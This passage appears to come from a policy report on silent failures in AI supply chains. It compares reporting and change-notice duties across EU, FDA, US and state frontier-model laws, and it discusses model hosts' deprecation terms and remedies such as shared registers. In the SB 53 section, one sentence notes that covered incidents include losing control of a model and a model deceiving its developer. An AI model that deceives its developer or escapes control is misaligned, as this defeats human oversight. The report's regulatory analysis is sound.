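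The hospital has a narrower duty. It must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Reports of malfunctions alone are voluntary. This rule would not require a US hospital that noticed the lower flag rate to report it, whereas the EU's AI Act would require a clinic that recognised the danger to do so.

The X-ray manufacturer needs new clearance for a software update if the update could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of its own machine. The manufacturer has little reason to test every AI product that reads the images, and the AI developers may learn of the update only from customers.

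The FDA also lets developers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA updated its guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. The developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they might have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could let the developer recalibrate its threshold for new X-ray software, which would shorten the time a badly adjusted system is used on patients. The plan covers the AI developer's changes, not the X-ray manufacturer's, so it helps only after the developer has learned of the update.

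### Automated vehicles and frontier models

Federal reporting requirements for driverless cars apply only after a crash. Under a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration amended in June 2025, manufacturers and operators must report the more serious crashes of automated vehicles within five days and some lesser ones monthly. Waymo would not have had to report its stalled cars in San Francisco under this order unless one was involved in a crash. A company also would not have to report a car that repeatedly drives at 50 kilometres an hour past a hidden 30 sign without crashing.

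The new state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, concern much larger dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of these models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous behaviour. They also include tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model, if either causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

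A server fault that made a hosted model slightly worse at reading medical notes would meet none of these descriptions, even if hospitals across the country relied on the model. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, and that a similar Illinois law starts at the same time. These laws apply to model developers, so a hospital or an X-ray manufacturer would have no duty under them.

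### Duties that begin with known harm

Most reporting deadlines in these laws start when someone learns of an injury, a crash or an attack. The wider triggers, such as a risk under Article 26 or a malfunction under FDA rules, still require someone to notice that the system is going wrong. A silent failure can delay this for years, and some of the harm may never come to light. If a patient developed a pressure sore after the bed scales switched to pounds, the nurses would have no reason to suspect the AI system, so no reporting deadline would start.

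Monitoring is the only duty here that applies before anyone suspects a problem, and the AI Act largely lets the developer decide what it involves. A developer that chooses poor measurements can follow its monitoring plan and still miss the update. The supplier knows when it made the update but usually has no duty to tell the AI system's developer. The next table lists the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

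| Duty | Who holds it | What triggers it | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written agreement on information and help (AI Act, Article 25) | Developer and its component suppliers | Use of a component in a high-risk system | None stated | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (medical devices) |
| Information for companies that build on a model (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | Keep up to date | 2 August 2025 |
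| Monitor; warn and suspend use (Article 26) | Deployer | Reason to suspect a risk | Without undue delay | As for Article 25 |
| Report a serious incident to the developer and authorities (Article 26) | Deployer | A serious incident it has identified | Immediately | As for Article 25 |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Developer | Sale of a high-risk system | Continuous | 2 August 2026, but with little effect before the high-risk rules start |
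| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | Developer | Harm with a likely link to the AI system; for medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | As for Article 72 |
| Medical-device incident report (EU) | Device manufacturer | A malfunction or decline in performance that led or might lead to serious harm | 15, 10 or 2 days | 26 May 2021 |
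| Security report (Cyber Resilience Act) | Product manufacturer | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | 11 September 2026 |
| Compensation (Product Liability Directive) | Makers of products and components | Damage from a defective product | Claim within three years of knowing | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Device report to the FDA | Device manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | In force |
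| Device report by a hospital (US) | Hospital or similar facility | Death or serious injury | 10 working days | In force |
| Crash report (US) | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | A crash that meets the order's criteria | 5 days or monthly | Current terms since June 2025 |
| Critical-incident report (California) | Frontier-model developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
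| Critical-incident report (New York) | Large frontier-model developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

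## Who is best placed to detect and report a harmful change?

In the example of the March 2029 update, the X-ray manufacturer knew when it had changed its software, the AI developer knew which images its system could handle, and the clinic's records showed that the system was flagging fewer women. Any two of them could probably have found the fault by sharing what they knew. But none of them had to contact the others until somebody suspected a danger.

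### What each party knows

| Party | Knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | What it changed and when | Which AI systems rely on its product, and how the change affects them |
| Developer | Which inputs it has tested, and how much variation its system tolerates | When a dependency changes at a particular site |
| Deployer | What the system is producing now, and later some of the outcomes | What changed, and whether the system can cope with it |

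In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of a company's view of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. In one of their examples, a home thermostat uses data from a national weather service, which gets readings from thermometers that other people own. If one of those owners moved a thermometer into the shade, the thermostat's maker would probably never find out.

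*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a risk created by a supplier may stay hidden from the organisation using the AI. The supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons, or it may not realise that it has created one. The risk may also be one that arises only when two companies' products work together, as happened in Grampian.

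### Giving the whole duty to one party

A common principle in the economics of law places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a manufacturer can prevent a harm for €1,000 and a clinic would have to spend €10,000, giving the duty to the clinic wastes €9,000. If the clinic cannot afford the €10,000, the harm goes unprevented.

The supplier already knows about a change, so it can easily report it before it takes effect. But an X-ray manufacturer cannot tell which changes are harmful without testing every AI product that reads its images. If it were liable for all those products, it might also delay updates that help radiologists.

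A developer can test its product once and share the result with every customer. It can also repair the product or recalibrate its threshold. But someone has to tell the developer about the change, and it usually depends on deployers for current data.

The deployer can detect harmful changes whatever their cause, including unannounced ones, and can stop using the system immediately. But if only deployers have a duty to detect and report these changes, hundreds of them may repeat the same investigation. Cobbe and colleagues point out that customers may struggle to work out where in the chain a problem arose. They also criticised the draft EU AI Act for making some customers responsible for how a model was built, which they could not check. Such a rule could encourage companies to claim assurance they do not have.

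In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer updates its machines at 100 clinics, which between them use ten AI products. Testing one product on the new images costs €5,000, and notifying one clinic costs €10.

| Who has the duty | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics only | Each clinic tests the product it uses | €500,000 |
| Manufacturer only | It tests all ten products | €50,000, plus ten licences |
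| Manufacturer and developers | The manufacturer notifies the clinics, which pass the notice on, and each developer tests its own product | €51,000 |

Sharing the duty costs about as much as giving it to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer doesn't have to license products from ten companies that may not want to supply them. Sharing has less of an advantage over separate testing by clinics if the clinics' machines have such different settings that one test cannot represent them all.

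### When nobody knows enough alone

The principle works well when one party can prevent the harm on its own. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody can reliably assess an AI system's risks, because nobody knows enough about both how it was made and how people use it. The party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost may then need help to do so.

Suppose preventing harm requires a notice from the supplier, a test by the developer and a response from the deployer. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three work 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time. If the supplier sends no notices, the figure is zero, however careful the developer and deployer are.

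The deployer's own monitoring can also detect harmful changes. If it catches 60% of them in time on its own, monitoring and notices together catch 1 − (0.27 × 0.4), or 89%. These percentages are also invented, but they show why the deployer should keep monitoring even when suppliers have a duty to give notice.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the user's own responsibility. For outside components, this would require the supplier to announce changes, the developer to state and test which changes its system can tolerate, and the deployer to monitor the output and stop using the system when necessary.

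When several parties share a duty, it can easily happen that nobody carries it out. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where poor records make a failure hard to trace and each company can plausibly blame another. *What's my role?* (2024) recommends modelling who is responsible for what while a safety-critical system is still in development. Once the system is deployed, the owner of the safety case could keep a list of these responsibilities, with a named person for each task, and check that notices and test results arrive.

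### Where engineers think their responsibility ends

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many acknowledged that their systems could do harm but thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with that harm.

One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which another company might turn into gun barrels. An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. The technical lead of a virtual-reality company, who was closer to the users, worried about relying on Facebook's platform because he did not trust it, but he was also glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

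A student building cancer-detection software said he did not know how the images were gathered or what the X-ray machine looked like. A developer in that position would have had trouble listing the machine's image processing as one of the system's key assumptions.

Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also lets an engineer regard customers and suppliers as somebody else's concern. Some participants still took an interest in how their software was later used, because of their company's reputation or their contact with customers.

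The interviews mostly concerned bias and misuse, not updates to dependencies. The sample was small, all but one of the participants were men, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release. They are weak evidence of how common these attitudes are today, but they show why a general instruction to "share responsibility" might not lead anyone to send a notice.

Widder and Nafus suggest three approaches. Companies could keep the present division of work but add what they know to a document that travels with the model. They could strengthen their links with each other through contracts, with customers asking suppliers harder questions. Or they could give up modularity and build each system with the people it affects. In their example of the last approach, a team creating a patient intake form met community health workers weekly for 19 months and every two weeks for another six months.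 A hospital might do this for one important system, but a model host could not do it with thousands of customers. Stronger contracts suit change notices best, because they can specify what the supplier must report and to whom.

More recent research offers little direct evidence on change notices. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that accountability for AI cannot be achieved under certain conditions, including supply chains and outsourcing. That seems too pessimistic for change notices, because a supplier can report an update without anyone first tracing a harm to it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations supply which others. Without that information, a supplier may not know whom to notify.

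### Four parties in breast screening

Mackenzie and colleagues divide responsibility in breast screening among AI developers, equipment manufacturers, screening units and medical physics services. They do not list each group's duties separately, but much of their advice applies to particular groups.

| Party | What the advice implies |
|---|---|
| AI developer | Train the system for differences in equipment and image processing |
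| Equipment manufacturer | Cooperate with the screening unit and its physics expert when changing a machine |
| Screening unit | Set up its machines alike, and monitor the AI system and image quality throughout their use |
| Medical physics service | Advise on changes, and look at machine settings as well as basic image quality |

The medical physics service is a useful addition to the usual three parties because it understands the machines, works with several screening units and does not sell the AI system. One service in the audit typically tests each machine every six months and keeps an image whose header records the software version. If updates happen at random times, these visits would detect an update three months after it happened, on average, which is too slow to be the main safeguard. Physics departments also generally do little routine testing of image processing, so this role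 would require extra work.

Mackenzie and colleagues call for close cooperation when a machine changes, but they do not say who must tell the AI developer. A screening unit would need to specify this in its contracts, for example by making its physicist responsible for passing on every notice to the developer.

### What model hosts promise

Model hosts already publish terms for withdrawing models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives customers at least 60 days' notice. An older version gave at least six months, subject to a footnote. The table compares four hosts' terms from 2026.

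| Host | Minimum notice for general models | What then happens to requests | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image models | The standard API stops accepting them | Safety or compliance concerns; previews may get only 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail with an error | Cloud platforms run by partners set their own dates |
| Microsoft | 60 days | Standard services switch to a newer model unless the customer opts out; reserved capacity returns an error | Security or compliance emergencies; previews get 30 days |
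| Google (Gemini API) | None stated in its release notes | Some fail; others go to a newer model | – |

These terms mainly cover the withdrawal or replacement of a named model. Microsoft also promises that a generally available model's weights and API will stay fixed, and that security patches to the software running it will not affect its outputs. None of the four sets a notice period for changes to routing, safety filters or the rest of the serving software. None of these terms would have covered Anthropic's faults in 2025.

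The longest notice periods apply to withdrawals that produce errors, which customers would notice anyway. Google has given much less notice of some replacements that let requests continue. On 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the change in its release notes the same day, although it may have warned customers elsewhere. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks, so such redirects are not limited to previews.

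In September, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. It later gave 29 days' notice before redirecting requests for them on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. The same day, Google announced that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Both models accept the same requests, but Google warned that Carbon may take longer and cost more on complex tasks.

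When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their service then stops working when the model is retired. That may be the safer choice for a hospital with a tested fallback.

A published minimum notice period does not ensure that customers get that much notice or know which models are affected. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its terms promise six for generally available models, and its list of retirements gives no reason for the difference. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether a notice naming only dated versions of GPT-5 models also covered the undated name "gpt-5-mini". OpenAI's published list includes both.

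Notices may also fail to reach the deployer. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells users of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. If a hospital buys an assistant built on Claude, any email will go to the company that built the assistant, which then has to tell the hospital.

### Compulsory change notices

Most deployers have too little bargaining power to get better terms on their own. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a large AI provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on it heavily. Providers can therefore offer standard contracts that let them change or withdraw a service at will and disclaim liability for its use. This is a good reason to legally require suppliers to give notice, at least when they know that customers use their products in high-risk systems.

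Suppliers should have to report any deliberate change that can noticeably alter the output for the same input, even if they don't think it is harmful, because they rarely know what each AI system tolerates. An X-ray manufacturer could process a set of raw images with the old and new software and give both versions to AI developers. Each developer could then measure the effect on its own system's scores, which a clinic that keeps only processed images cannot easily do. A model host could run the same prompts before and after an update and report how many answers changed by more than the usual random variation.

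A supplier would have to report an accidental fault soon after finding it and list the dates and products affected, so that deployers could recheck past results. Urgent security fixes would need an exception to any waiting period, and the supplier would send the notice at the same time as the fix.

Such a rule could produce far more notices than anyone would read. Releasebot lists ten entries from Google's release notes for November 2026, and only three announced that requests for an existing model would go to a different model. One of those three was mainly about a new video model. Notices in a standard machine-readable form would help, because a program could compare them with a deployer's list of dependencies and discard any that don't apply. OpenAI and Microsoft already publish retirement dates in this form, so extending it to changes in behaviour seems feasible.

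Suppliers may also object that notices would reveal trade secrets. But a manufacturer can say that it has changed its sharpening without publishing the method, and customers will see the new images anyway. A notice as vague as "several enhancements" would be little use. If a useful description would reveal too much, the supplier could give the details to an independent tester under a confidentiality agreement.

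Unpaid open-source maintainers have a stronger objection. Anyone can download their work without giving a name, so they often can't contact the people who use it. One participant in Widder and Nafus's study worked for a company that offered the same software both openly and through a download that required an email address. He preferred the second method because it let the company know who its users were and write to them. A volunteer should not have to collect addresses or test other companies' products. A developer that builds the library into its product can usually keep the old version until it has tested the new one, so the duty is easier for that developer to meet. Maintainers could still reasonably be expected to keep a public list of changes.

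### Registers and confidential reports

A shared register would let one organisation's discovery help others. The first clinic to find that an X-ray update had raised its recall rate could record the machine, the software versions, the AI product and the size of the effect. Other clinics could check the register before accepting the update. Because clinics often update at different times, a report made after the first failure could still prevent later ones.

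The entries would need common definitions, because companies use "deprecated" differently and a register that copied the word from each of them would mislead its users. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" while it still works and has a retirement date. Google used the word on 8 October for models whose requests it was already redirecting. In Microsoft's documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers, but the value "Deprecated" in its API means the model no longer works at all.

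Someone would also have to check the reports, since an apparent effect of a change may come from drift or a local mistake. A supplier should be able to reply to a report, but not remove it merely because it disagrees.

A confidential reporting system like the one in US aviation could help engineers who know about an unannounced change to an AI system but fear the consequences of raising it. Widder and Nafus describe a team that quietly gave low priority to a project for tracking garment workers until the client left, which suggests that employees sometimes avoid formal objections. In the aviation system, pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional breaches they report promptly, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

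Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but staff using an AI system may not notice a silent failure. Confidential reports would add little where nobody is monitoring the system. It should be possible to remove the names of people and hospitals from a report, but the component and version must stay, and these may identify the supplier. Confidential reporting seems more useful as a supplement to notices than as a replacement.

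### Independent test sets

Mackenzie and colleagues call for independent tests of how well AI systems perform when images change. A national screening programme could keep a set of raw images with known outcomes, process them with each new version of the X-ray software, and run every approved AI system on the results. It could then find problems before an update reached any clinic, which would be particularly helpful for updates that a clinic cannot reverse.

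The programme would need a supply of raw images, the cooperation of manufacturers and many tests at the start. The UK audit found 36 combinations of machine model and main software version, so testing five AI products on all of them would take 180 tests, before allowing for different settings. After that, each new version for one model would require only five more tests. This seems practical for breast screening, where there are few manufacturers and the outcomes matter greatly. It would be much harder for web pages or general-purpose tools, which may change every day and have a very wide range of uses.

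The test images would have to stay private, or developers could tune their products to them. The images would also need to be replaced regularly as machines and patients change. Even a good national set would not represent every clinic's settings, so clinics would still need local monitoring.

### Deployers too small to monitor

If ten clinics that each scan 50 women a month pooled their flag counts, the AI developer could collect the 50 results needed to detect a large change in about three days instead of a month. Pooling works well when a hosted model changes for everyone at once. If only one clinic's X-ray machine has changed, the other nine clinics' normal results may hide the problem. The developer therefore needs to group the counts by software version and site, but the affected clinic would still take a month to produce 50 results.

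For changes that reach one site at a time, a small deployer gains more from advance notice and from tests done elsewhere. A medical physics service or a regional hospital could also monitor several clinics, so that each clinic does not need its own expert. The small clinic would still need to know whom to call and be able to stop using the AI system. If it cannot do that, a developer should not sell it a system whose safety depends on local monitoring.
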